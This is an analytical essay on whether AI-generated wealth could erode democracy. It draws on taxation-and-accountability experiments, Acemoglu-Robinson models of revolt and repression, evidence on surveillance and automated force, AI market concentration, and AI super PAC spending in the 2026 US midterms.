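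Most of this dispute is about whether autocracies become democratic, but for rich countries it is more relevant whether existing democracies survive a windfall. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. This is encouraging for countries like Norway but less so for weaker democracies, and Drago and Laine note that 2024 was the 19th year in a row in which freedom declined worldwide.

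Venezuela's history is a reason not to rely too much on elections alone. The country was an oil-funded democracy for about forty years before Hugo Chávez came to power in 1999 and weakened many of its institutions. Oil was at most one of several causes, and Venezuela's institutions had never been as strong as Norway's.

### What people do when the state asks them for money

If taxation leads people to demand a say, the effect should be visible in how individual taxpayers behave. The best test was in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the provincial government launched its first citywide property tax campaign in 2016. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), could measure the campaign's effects because the government randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, wrote a tax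 number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to go to the tax ministry to pay, and almost nobody did.

The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. It also made people more politically active. Weigel counted who attended town hall meetings with officials and who submitted anonymous evaluations of the government to a drop box in the city centre. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time. Participation was about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, which implies a rise from roughly 16 per cent to 21 per cent. Weigel measured this an average of eight months after the tax collection and saw no sign of the effect fading.

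People registered as taxpayers were more likely to participate, whether or not they had paid the tax. Most comments at the meetings were demands for better public services or more of a say in exchange for paying in future. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel concludes that bargaining fits the evidence best. It cannot be the whole explanation, because some participants had already paid and had nothing to withhold. The campaign also seems to have persuaded people that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so worth talking to.

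This is economic leverage on a small scale. Nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed neighbourhoods still had money that the government wanted, and some of them used this to make demands. A government that never sent collectors would not have given them that opportunity. But the experiment measured what citizens did, and higher attendance at meetings need not mean that officials give in. Kananga also started from almost nothing, whereas AI would reduce taxation in countries where people have been voting for generations. People there might keep making demands out of habit.

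In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) tested the same idea with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. Canvassers used game boards to show participants where the district's money came from. For a randomly chosen half, they moved 4,000 of a household's 14,000 rupiah to the government's side of the board as a tax. The other half paid no tax in the exercise and heard about the share of the budget that came from windfalls. Everyone could then return a postcard saying whether they were satisfied with the district government.

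The tax exercise made people more willing to monitor the government and more likely to oppose those in office. In an early version of the results, Paler reported increases of five percentage points in monitoring the budget and six in using the postcard to complain. The tax group was no more likely to return a postcard at all, or to say they would contact officials or join a protest. The effects are small, but so was the tax, which existed only on a board. In 2022, a team using Paler's data and code reproduced seven of eight claims from the study, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a public record of replication attempts. The team checked the calculations but did not test whether people elsewhere would respond the same way.

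Paler also told some participants how the district spent its budget, including that only about 30 per cent went directly on programmes and services for citizens. Among these participants, the windfall group cared as much about misused money as the tax group. This is probably the most hopeful result in this research for citizens of an AI-funded state. People who pay less tax may take less interest in the budget, but they seem to mind misuse just as much when they are shown how the money is spent.

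Experiments in Ghana and Uganda found that, even without such help, people were as willing to demand scrutiny of other public revenue as of taxes. In *Taxation without representation*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2017) gave people the chance to sign petitions and donate money to have public revenue scrutinized. About half did so, whether the money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. The result was the same among people who paid taxes and among the wealthier and better educated.

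The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), offers two possible reasons. Value-added tax is hidden in the price of goods, so people may not notice paying it, and Ghanaians and Ugandans may feel that all public money is theirs, whatever its source. The first reason matters well beyond Africa because indirect taxes now bring in most of the world's tax revenue and may mobilize people much less than direct ones, according to *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020). If so, many governments had already weakened the link between taxation and demands for accountability before AI.

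A sense of ownership is also harder to create for some kinds of revenue than for others. Alvarado and colleagues (2024) ran a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, varying the source of the money but not the size of the budget. They found it easier to make people feel that local taxes belonged to them than that mining fees did, though many knew too little about their taxes to feel much ownership of those either. A government that wanted its citizens to watch over its AI revenue might have to build that sense of ownership, perhaps by paying them a visible dividend from a public wealth fund.

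Still, people who feel that public money is theirs cannot withhold it if it does not come from them. The Ghanaians who signed petitions about oil revenue could complain about how the government spent it, but they could not stop the government from receiving it. Owners in Kananga could also refuse to pay. The experiments in Indonesia, Ghana and Uganda measured how much people wanted to hold a government to account. They do not show whether a government that does not need their money will listen.

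### Where oil is a poor guide to AI

Unlike an oil field, an AI company can respond to high taxes by moving its profits abroad and building its next data centre in another country, even if it cannot move the last one. Bates and Lien's 1985 model of tax bargaining implies that governments have most reason to please taxpayers who could take their wealth elsewhere. If a few AI companies supplied a third of the budget, the state would still have to bargain for its revenue, but with far fewer people, and those companies would hold some of the bargaining power that taxpayers in general hold now.

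If mobile wealth makes the rich less afraid of voters, as von Knebel's review suggests, the owners of AI may not feel very threatened by democracy. But the same mobility would make elections less useful to everyone else. Voters could elect a party that promised them a large share of AI profits, only for those profits to move abroad. Drago and Laine similarly warn that a state that taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind its competitors.

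Many countries would have no AI revenue comparable to an oil state's income from oil. If Portuguese accountants lose their jobs to a Californian company's AI service, Portugal loses their income tax, and most of the profit arises in the United States. Portugal's government would be short of money and would need whatever its remaining workers and businesses could pay. Portuguese citizens might therefore keep more leverage over their state than Americans do over theirs, but the state would have less to give them and little influence over the company.

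Rich democracies also start from a different political position. Most oil autocracies were never democracies, so their rulers did not have to cancel elections or get past independent courts to stay in power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when average citizens contribute less in taxes, the state has less to lose by rolling back their civil liberties. That seems right, but having less to lose does not give a government a reason to do it, and in a country like the one Holden describes, a government that tried would also have to overcome judges, officials and journalists. This is a good reason to expect rich democracies to do better than Equatorial Guinea, but a weaker reason to expect them to do as well as Norway, since even Norway's state has always relied on its people's work.

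The tax link may also be less important than this comparison assumes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and strongly agrees with most of *Gradual Disempowerment*, does not think the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He mentions Mitt Romney's remarks during the 2012 presidential campaign about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those Americans had the same vote as anyone else, and the remarks did not help him. Pensioners are an even clearer case, because in many rich countries they receive more from the state than they pay in, and politicians still court them because they vote in large numbers.

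Mowshowitz thinks that ordinary people already have little influence, and that what they have comes mainly from what they could do if the powerful ignored them, such as refusing to work or rebelling. Refusing to pay taxes gives them less leverage, at least in rich countries, where employers usually deduct income tax before workers see the money. An American who wanted to bargain like the homeowners of Kananga would already have paid most of the tax. But if AI profits replaced wages as the main source of revenue, even workers who had never considered refusing to pay would lose the government's financial interest in their earning well.

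## The threat of revolt and the cost of repression

People who can no longer hurt a government by refusing to work or pay can still try to overthrow it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known theory of how this threat produced democracy. In their account, a rich elite gives ordinary people the vote because it fears losing everything in a revolution and has no cheaper way to prevent one. AI could push that decision in opposite directions, by making the elite richer and by making a revolution harder to carry out.

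### When revolt pays

The simplest version of the model has a rich elite and a larger group of poorer citizens. The elite receives a share θ (theta) of all income. If the citizens revolt, they always win, the elite loses everything, and the upheaval destroys a share μ (mu) of income. The citizens divide what is left. Together they have 1 − θ of the original income if they stay at home and 1 − μ if they revolt, so revolt pays when

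1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ.

Citizens gain from a revolt when the elite's share of income is larger than the share a revolution would destroy. Suppose the economy produces 100, the elite gets 60, and a revolution would destroy 40. The citizens have 40 now and would have 60 afterwards, so they revolt unless something changes. The original paper, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), uses μ for the share that survives, so its formula looks different but rests on the same comparison.

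The elite can pay the citizens, repress them or give them the vote. Payments of 20 a year would leave the citizens as well off as a revolution would, but only if the citizens could count on them continuing. The citizens may be dangerous only for the moment, perhaps because a recession has left them with little to lose, and they know that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. If they think there is an even chance that the payments will continue, a promise of 20 is worth only 10 to them. The elite would have to promise 40, and it may not be able to raise that much, because people hide income or earn less when taxes are very high. If taxes can raise at most 30 for the citizens, the elite's best promise is worth 15, which is too little to prevent a revolt.

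The vote solves this problem by letting the citizens set the tax. They would take the full 30 every year, which gives them 70 and makes revolution pointless. The elite keeps 30, which is better than nothing, but it would prefer repression if that cost less than half of its income of 60. The model therefore predicts democracy when revolt is tempting, promises are hard to believe and repression is expensive.

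Oddly, this means citizens are less likely to win the vote when the threat of revolt is constant than when it is occasional. If they are organized well enough to revolt in almost any year, the elite has to keep paying them, so they can believe its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state. They circulated a correction to the paper in 2018, but the condition for revolt is simple enough to check by hand.

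The 2000 model also assumes that the elite can never take the vote back. If that were true, citizens who already had the vote could lose the power to revolt without losing anything else. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2001) drops this assumption and allows the rich to mount a coup. They have more reason to do so in a very unequal country, because voters there tax them more heavily. The poor would like to promise low taxes to keep democracy, but the rich can't rely on that promise either. Argentina's democracy fell to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and returned in 1946, 1973 and 1983. On this theory, an AI boom that concentrated income would give the rich a stronger motive to end a democracy, and whether they tried would depend on how much they stood to lose from a coup.

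### Why concessions could stop as inequality grows

Suppose AI raises the elite's share of income from 60 to 90 percent because machines now generate the income that workers used to earn. If a revolt still destroyed 40 percent of all income, it would be much more tempting to citizens than before. But if AI also raised the expected loss from a revolt from 40 to 95 percent, citizens could expect to end up with 5 percent of the original income, half of the 10 percent they already have.

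| | Elite's share | Expected loss from revolt | Citizens' income without revolt | Citizens' expected income from revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 |
| Richer elite, same loss | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 60 |
| Richer elite, larger loss | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 |

In the last case, the elite no longer has to pay, repress or share power. Before AI, an elite that chose to buy off a revolt had to bring the citizens up to 60, but now it can leave them with 10. They may still be richer than before if the economy has grown. If output is ten times as large, they have 100, but they have no means of demanding any of the other 900.

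A revolt can have an expected loss of 0.95 even if it would destroy much less than 95 per cent of the economy. In the simple model every revolt succeeds. If a revolt can fail, and failed rebels end up with nothing, its expected value is its chance of success multiplied by what survives. If 60 per cent of the economy would survive, a one-in-twelve chance of success gives an expected value of 5 per cent. The owners of AI might also be able to make a victory worthless by switching off their systems remotely or running them in another country.

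The example works only because the odds of a successful revolt worsen faster than inequality grows. Citizens with 10 who would have 60 after winning would still gain on average by revolting if their chance of success were better than one in six. If the elite took 99 of every 100, a chance better than one in sixty would be enough. An elite that wanted to be safe would therefore leave people with something, but less and less as its defences improved. Real rebels also risk prison and death, which makes failure worse than in these sums, but people rebel for reasons other than income.

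Greater inequality also makes an elite more willing to repress. If a revolt destroys 40, buying peace costs the elite 20 of its 60 before AI and 50 of its 90 afterwards, even if the citizens trust its promises completely. The elite would therefore accept repression that cost up to a third of its income before AI and up to 56 per cent afterwards. In the model, countries therefore democratize at middling levels of inequality. Citizens of very equal countries have little to gain from revolt, and the elite of a very unequal country would rather repress than share.

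Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that this focus on inequality neglects how hard it is to act together. Everyone benefits from a successful revolution, even those who stayed home, so each person would rather let others take the risk. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) answered that rebels can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who did not join. That might work for confiscated land, but it is hard to see how rebels could withhold better laws or free elections. If Apolte is right, AI's effect on people's ability to organize may matter more than its effect on their share of income.

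### The riots before Britain's Reform Act

Researchers cannot directly measure how frightened an elite was, so they test the theory using unrest that affected some places more than others. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) studies the Swing riots, an uprising of English farm labourers that began in Kent in August 1830. The riots peaked between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. The second election was in effect a referendum on a bill to reform Parliament, which the House of Commons had approved by 302 votes to 301. The Whigs and a few Radicals supported reform, while nearly all the Tories opposed it.

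Aidt and Franck located 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. After allowing for earlier election results and local conditions, they found that each additional riot raised the share of seats won by reformers by about 0.47 percentage points. Between the two elections, that share rose 13.7 points, from 42.9 per cent to 56.6 per cent. By this estimate, the riots account for 5.2 points, or 38 per cent, of the increase, though Aidt and Franck call it "about half".

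Aidt and Franck's other methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole increase. One of these uses each constituency's travelling time from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, because rioting spread along the main roads. Aidt and Franck also found that the riots were not associated with the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. This suggests that the riots had not simply broken out in places that already favoured reform. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no clear difference, so voters seem to have reacted to violence they could see for themselves.

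The rioting farm labourers could not vote before the Reform Act of 1832 or after it. The Act enlarged the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent, mainly by admitting people with some property. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model, such a partial extension would be useless, because it does not give the poor control over taxes. The Whig leaders had also favoured limited reform long before the riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them. The study is therefore good evidence that unrest pushes people with power towards reform, but weaker evidence that they share power with the people they fear, since the reformers of 1832 may have been recruiting allies against the rioters.

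Britain's later reforms fit the theory better. Parliament extended the vote to many more men in 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent by 1927. In the figures Acemoglu and Robinson use, the Gini coefficient of inequality (0 is complete equality, 1 the maximum) for England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. A growing number of skilled workers explains part of that fall. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also helped to widen the vote, especially for women, but they maintain that fear of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

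Research on other countries supports a link between unrest and reform. Aidt and Jensen's study of European suffrage reforms fits the theory. They measured the threat to each government by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which helps to rule out the possibility that a country's own reforms caused the unrest. *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), a column by Aidt and co-authors reprinted by Naked Capitalism, reports that in Africa, riots brought on by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. But a drought can also weaken a government in other ways, such as by reducing its revenue, so the riots may not account for the whole increase.

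### Who protests and whether it still works

The people best able to bring down a dictatorship have often been the workers it depended on. *Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) records which social groups dominated mass movements against governments around the world between 1900 and 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were the most likely to lead to democracy, and this result held when the researchers accounted for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed, and peasant movements rarely led to democracy.

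The same researchers' summary for general readers, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), credits the workers' success to organization. Unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties helped workers to coordinate, and workers could also stop production, which students cannot do. Part of their success may have another explanation, since countries with many industrial workers may have been readier for democracy in ways that are hard to measure. Even so, the pattern is a reason to doubt that revolt would protect citizens after strikes lose their force. If AI and robots replaced most industrial workers, opposition would depend on groups with a weaker record.

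Protest has also become less effective in general. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) examined campaigns for democracy with at least 1,000 participants between 1900 and 2019. Averaged over the whole period, dictatorships were more likely to become democracies during such a campaign or in the two years after it. But when Dahl and colleagues let the effect vary over time, it was clearly positive only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, with a peak just before 2000.

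A few famous cases do not explain this pattern. In simulations, Dahl and colleagues had to turn more than 20 randomly chosen successes from the peak years into failures before the peak noticeably flattened. They had to turn about 10 failures since 2010 into successes to remove much of the decline. For most of the twentieth century, protest also helped remove individual rulers, even when another dictator followed, but that effect had disappeared by about 2010.

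The evidence does not single out digital surveillance as the cause of the decline, though it is an obvious candidate. Dahl and colleagues found that neither changes in repression nor changes in the movements themselves matched the timing. They doubt that any one factor is responsible and suggest looking at rulers' incentives and the international environment. The decline also began around 2000, long before police could make much use of facial recognition.

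These findings fit poorly with a theory in which the threat of revolt works in much the same way in every period. They do not refute it, because a frightened elite might make reforms before any campaign begins, and this method would not count those reforms as a result of protest. But they suggest that many people living under dictatorships had lost much of this leverage before AI could have taken it away.

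### Soldiers and police who can refuse

A revolt's success often depends on whether the people ordered to stop it obey. In December 1989 the Romanian regime used its army against demonstrators. The army changed sides, leaving only the secret police loyal, and the regime fell. Six months earlier, Chinese troops had obeyed orders to clear Tiananmen Square with tanks, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

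A mass army gives ordinary people influence in wartime too, as it did in revolutionary France. Von Knebel, citing work by Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, says leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they also extended political rights to those who served. The review also describes the vote as a way to make promises to soldiers believable. Recruits risk their lives now for rewards that may come only after the war, when the government no longer needs them, and the vote gives them some means of insisting on those rewards. Acemoglu and Robinson's model involves the same problem of trust, but here the government fears a foreign army rather than a revolt.

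A government that could defend itself mainly with drones would have less reason to reward its citizens for military service, and it could also use similar machines against them. The American military's Replicator programme, which began in 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems.

### How AI could make repression cheaper

Surveillance can stop a revolt before anyone has to give an order to fire. Aidt and Franck draw on the economist Timur Kuran's theory that people hide their willingness to rebel until they see enough others doing it. Suppose a town has 1,000 unhappy residents. One would protest alone, another would join if one person were already protesting, another would join two people, and so on, until all 1,000 are in the street. But if the police detain the second person the night before, the third sees only one protester instead of the two they need, so everyone except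 the first stays at home.

In the past, secret police needed informants to report what people said and officers to read the reports, which limited how many people they could watch. AI can read messages, recognize faces and trace who knows whom with far fewer staff. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance in 2019, and 64 of them were using facial recognition. Many of the 75 were democracies, so the count doesn't show how many countries use the technology for repression.

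Some of the best evidence that facial recognition reduces protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local authorities bought more of these systems after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including for commercial customers, so demand for political control helped improve the technology. However, most local protests in China do not aim to overthrow the government, and surveillance that prevents a march over unpaid wages might fail against a nationwide uprising.

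Even with facial recognition, police can refuse to act, because officers still have to arrest the protesters that cameras identify. Automated force would leave far fewer people in a position to refuse. Suppose a ruler needs 5,000 riot police, each paid $50,000 a year, for a total of $250 million. If 50 operators could do the same job with machines, the ruler could pay each of them $1 million and spend only $50 million on wages. Many of the 5,000 police would have friends or relatives in the crowds they face, and it would be much easier to find and monitor 50 loyal people.

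In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, surveillance raises citizens' expected loss from a revolt, and automated force lowers the cost of repression. Either could remove the elite's reason to share power. Von Knebel thinks both contribute to democratic decline but ranks them below the automation of work and rising inequality. That ranking is hard to test because the causes would reinforce each other. Mass unemployment, for instance, would give people more reason to rebel while machines made rebellion less likely to succeed.

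Von Knebel also argues that automated forces could entrench dictators by making coups against them less likely. In a democracy, the same forces might make a coup easier. To seize parliament today, a general has to persuade or deceive many soldiers, any of whom might warn the government or refuse to move. The general would have fewer people to convince if he could command the machines through a few technicians.

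Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the most brutal governments in history relied on people, which gave them some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. They also expect AI to give states far more influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for citizens to coordinate. If citizens never agreed on what was wrong, they would pose little threat, even to a government with ordinary police.

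### Peaceful transitions and the people machines still need

Revolt may have mattered less to democracy than this account implies. Von Knebel notes that most transitions to democracy were led by elites or negotiated between elites and the people they had excluded, and that such transitions have been unusually unlikely to be reversed. If democracy usually came about without a revolution, it might not depend on citizens being able to start one.

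But Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts peaceful reform led by the elite, because in their model the elite extends the vote to prevent a revolution. The Reform Act passed through the existing Parliament, though riots still seem to have helped it pass. Peaceful transitions count against the theory only if the elite had little to fear, and counting them does not show how often that was true. Treisman's finding that deliberate power-sharing explains at most about a third of democratizations is a stronger objection, because it gives reason to doubt that elites were making this calculation. The low rate of reversal is also encouraging, but all of those democracies had human soldiers and police.

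Automated forces would also still depend on people, because drones need spare parts, electricity, software updates and repairs. The fewer people a ruler relies on, the more each of them matters. If ten riot police refuse an order, the ruler loses 0.2 per cent of a force of 5,000, but ten operators are a fifth of a force of 50. A single engineer with the right access might be able to disable the whole automated force.

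This protects citizens only if those few people are willing to take their side. A ruler can choose operators for their loyalty and pay them very well, so they may have as little reason to help everyone else as the last indispensable workers in an automated firm. Some of the people a ruler depends on may also live abroad. A government that imports its drones or computer chips can lose its supply if the supplier objects to how it uses them. That may restrain the government, but the power to refuse then belongs to a foreign company or state, whose interests may have little to do with the protesters'.

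If robots lag behind software, soldiers and police officers could be among the last people a ruler still needed in large numbers. They could use that position to protect their neighbours or to demand higher pay for controlling them.

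## How ownership of AI could become rule by a few

Techno-oligarchy takes two steps. First, the income from AI gathers in few hands, which depends mainly on markets. Then the people who receive it gain control of policy, which depends mainly on politics. The first step could happen without the second. Billionaires in most democracies live under some laws they dislike, and voters can still tax them.

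In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about extreme personal wealth and about close ties between AI companies and the government. He compares today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, which equalled about 2 per cent of US output. The richest person's fortune already exceeds that share, before AI has had most of its economic effect, and Amodei thinks personal fortunes could reach trillions of dollars. Data centres account for a large part of American economic growth, which gives the government a political interest in the companies' success. Amodei sees signs of this in tech companies' reluctance to criticize the government and in the government's hostility to regulating AI.

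The economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that AI is arriving in America when a handful of billionaires already have enormous political influence. He thinks the damage would very likely have been limited if AI had arrived in the 1950s or 1960s, when the country had steeply progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy. Today's concentration of wealth is both a cause and an effect of low taxes on capital and weak protection for workers, so AI would strengthen this existing cycle. Krugman allows that AI might also provoke a backlash against the oligarchy.

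### An economy with owners but no middle class

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models a society where a few owners, called oligarchs, already decide policy, to examine whether they would benefit from keeping everyone else reasonably well off.

People in the model buy one of each good, in order of need, until their money runs out. They start with food and clothes and might eventually buy a dishwasher. Anyone can make any good by an old method that uses a lot of ordinary labour. For each good, one oligarch owns a modern method that uses less ordinary labour but needs the same number of skilled staff however much it produces, so it is profitable only if enough people buy the good.

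AI then replaces the skilled staff. Each oligarch gains by replacing their own, since one firm's staff are a negligible share of its customers. But when all the oligarchs do this, skills no longer raise wages, and everybody else earns what an unskilled worker does. The middle class disappears, and goods high on the list lose their mass market.

Suppose an unskilled worker earns $10,000 a year, and each good costs $1,000 to make by the old method and $500 by the modern one. Oligarchs charge $1,000, because at any higher price producers using the old method would undercut them. Each worker can afford ten goods, so they go without a dishwasher, which is eleventh on their list of priorities. If the government taxed profits at one-third and shared the revenue equally, workers could afford twelve goods.

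| | No tax | One-third tax on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker's income | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Goods each worker buys | 10 | 12 |
| Profit per worker on each of the first ten goods | $500 | $333 |
| Profit per worker on the eleventh and twelfth goods | $0 | $333 each |
| All oligarchs' profit per worker | $5,000 | $4,000 |

The result depends on how the oligarchs settle their differences. In one version of the model, a single oligarch decides. A bread producer would choose AI without a tax, since everybody buys bread. A dishwasher producer would choose AI with a tax that raised just enough for workers to afford dishwashers. If the state could not collect that much, the dishwasher producer might prefer to block AI, so that skilled workers kept their jobs and incomes. Saint-Paul calls this "post-Fordism" and compares it to Henry Ford's decision to pay higher wages.

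In the other version, oligarchs bid for policies by offering money to a self-interested politician, and the policy with the highest total wins. The producers of the first ten goods would lose $1,667 per worker from the tax, while the producers of the other two would gain only $667, so the first group can outbid the second. Saint-Paul shows that bidding over the tax rate in this way drives it to zero. The oligarchs might still block AI if popular pressure made heavy redistribution unavoidable, or if they valued staying in business for its own sake.

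Saint-Paul's model shows what owners would want if they ruled, but it assumes that they rule without explaining how they came to power. Saint-Paul calls this assumption "a reasonable representation of true power in modern societies", and notes that a typical worker with the power to decide would choose to tax profits. The model also assumes that no newcomer can use AI to compete with an oligarch. If newcomers could, the price of each good would fall towards $500. Workers could then buy 20 goods with the same $10,000, and the owners would earn almost nothing.

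### Whether AI income will gather in few hands

Newcomers will probably struggle to compete. Training an AI model costs a great deal, but answering each question costs very little, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest cost per answer. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found concentration within and across several layers of the industry. A company with a popular model may also collect more data from its users, which could help it improve the model and attract more users.

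Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a competitor willing to wait does not have to match the leader's spending. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. They also think user data now matters little, because companies improve their models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers.

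Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, about six times its present size. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profit to 1 per cent of revenue, or $100 billion each. Together they would earn about 0.06 per cent of world output. Customers would get nearly all the benefit, and inequality of wealth might fall. Yet Goldstein and Salib call these companies "immensely powerful". A company that did 1.5 per cent of the world's work could cause enormous trouble by stopping, however little profit it made.

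Much of the competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In December 2026 the best of them were Chinese and a few months behind the best closed models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them. But companies can withhold the weights of new models, as Alibaba did in November when it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max. A lag of a few months would also matter more if AI sped up AI research, because in that time the leader might make progress that now takes years.

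The companies to worry about most may be the hardware suppliers rather than the model makers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each stage of AI production with an index that sums the squares of firms' percentage shares. Four equal firms score 2,500 and a single firm scores 10,000, and American regulators treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The use of leading models scores about 1,150, and cloud computing 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms supply, scores 4,174. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because one company makes them all.

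These suppliers could hold considerable economic leverage even if they never raised their prices. Akimitsu points out that such inputs are a small part of the final cost, so a higher price would hardly matter, but losing the input would. Dockworkers who could hold up a ship had similar leverage. Antitrust law offers little help, because many of these suppliers are foreign or state-controlled. The index is also limited because it measures market shares, not who owns the firms or who profits.

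Competition between AI companies affects which owners get the money and how much customers save, but it does not make employers need workers again. In *How to Count AIs*, Goldstein, Salib and Yonathan Arbel say there is a good chance that the returns from automation will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology, unless the law changes. Even if the returns spread across all companies, they would go mostly to the rich, because the wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, according to the Federal Reserve. A broad shift of income from workers to owners of capital therefore looks more likely than three or four AI billionaires receiving nearly everything.

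### Whether policy already follows the wealthy

The best-known evidence on the second step is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans at different incomes wanted with what the government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of the average citizen made almost no difference. The government adopted about 18 per cent of changes when one in five affluent people supported them, and about 45 per cent when four in five did.

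Critics reply that affluent and average Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group is influencing policy. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle class on 47 per cent. Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) argued that the original method would tend to miss any influence the average citizen had.

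These replies weaken the claim that the United States is already an oligarchy, but they offer less reassurance about the future. If middle-class people often get what they want because richer people want it too, their influence depends on the two groups continuing to agree. AI could make them disagree about taxes and welfare, since one group would live on profits and the other on whatever the state gave it.

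The "affluent" in this research were also much less wealthy than oligarchs. Gilens and Page used people at the 90th percentile of income, whose households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. Many of them were lawyers, managers and engineers, whose work AI might replace. Surveys reach too few billionaires to measure their influence in the same way, so the data may understate the political influence of great wealth. The data may equally reflect the influence of educated professionals, which could shrink along with their economic leverage.

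European studies find a similar tilt in countries where campaigns cost far less. In *Not Just Money* (2021), Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer found that German policy followed the preferences of better-off and better-educated citizens more closely than those of poorer ones. Schakel's *Unequal Policy Responsiveness in the Netherlands* (2021) reached a similar result. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), Persson and Sundell's comparison of many countries, found a small advantage for the rich. Campaign donations therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Well-off people also vote more often, and many politicians are well-off themselves.

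### What AI money achieved in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry made its first large attempt to influence American elections in 2026. AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit behind it, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

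The AI industry got little for its money. Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general-election race. Stan puts its spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts total AI money in the race at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to a Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White found that the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency money lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the election. However, most of that money came from cryptocurrency, including more than $64 million in Ohio.

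The two AI networks' most expensive contest against each other was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by The Intercept.

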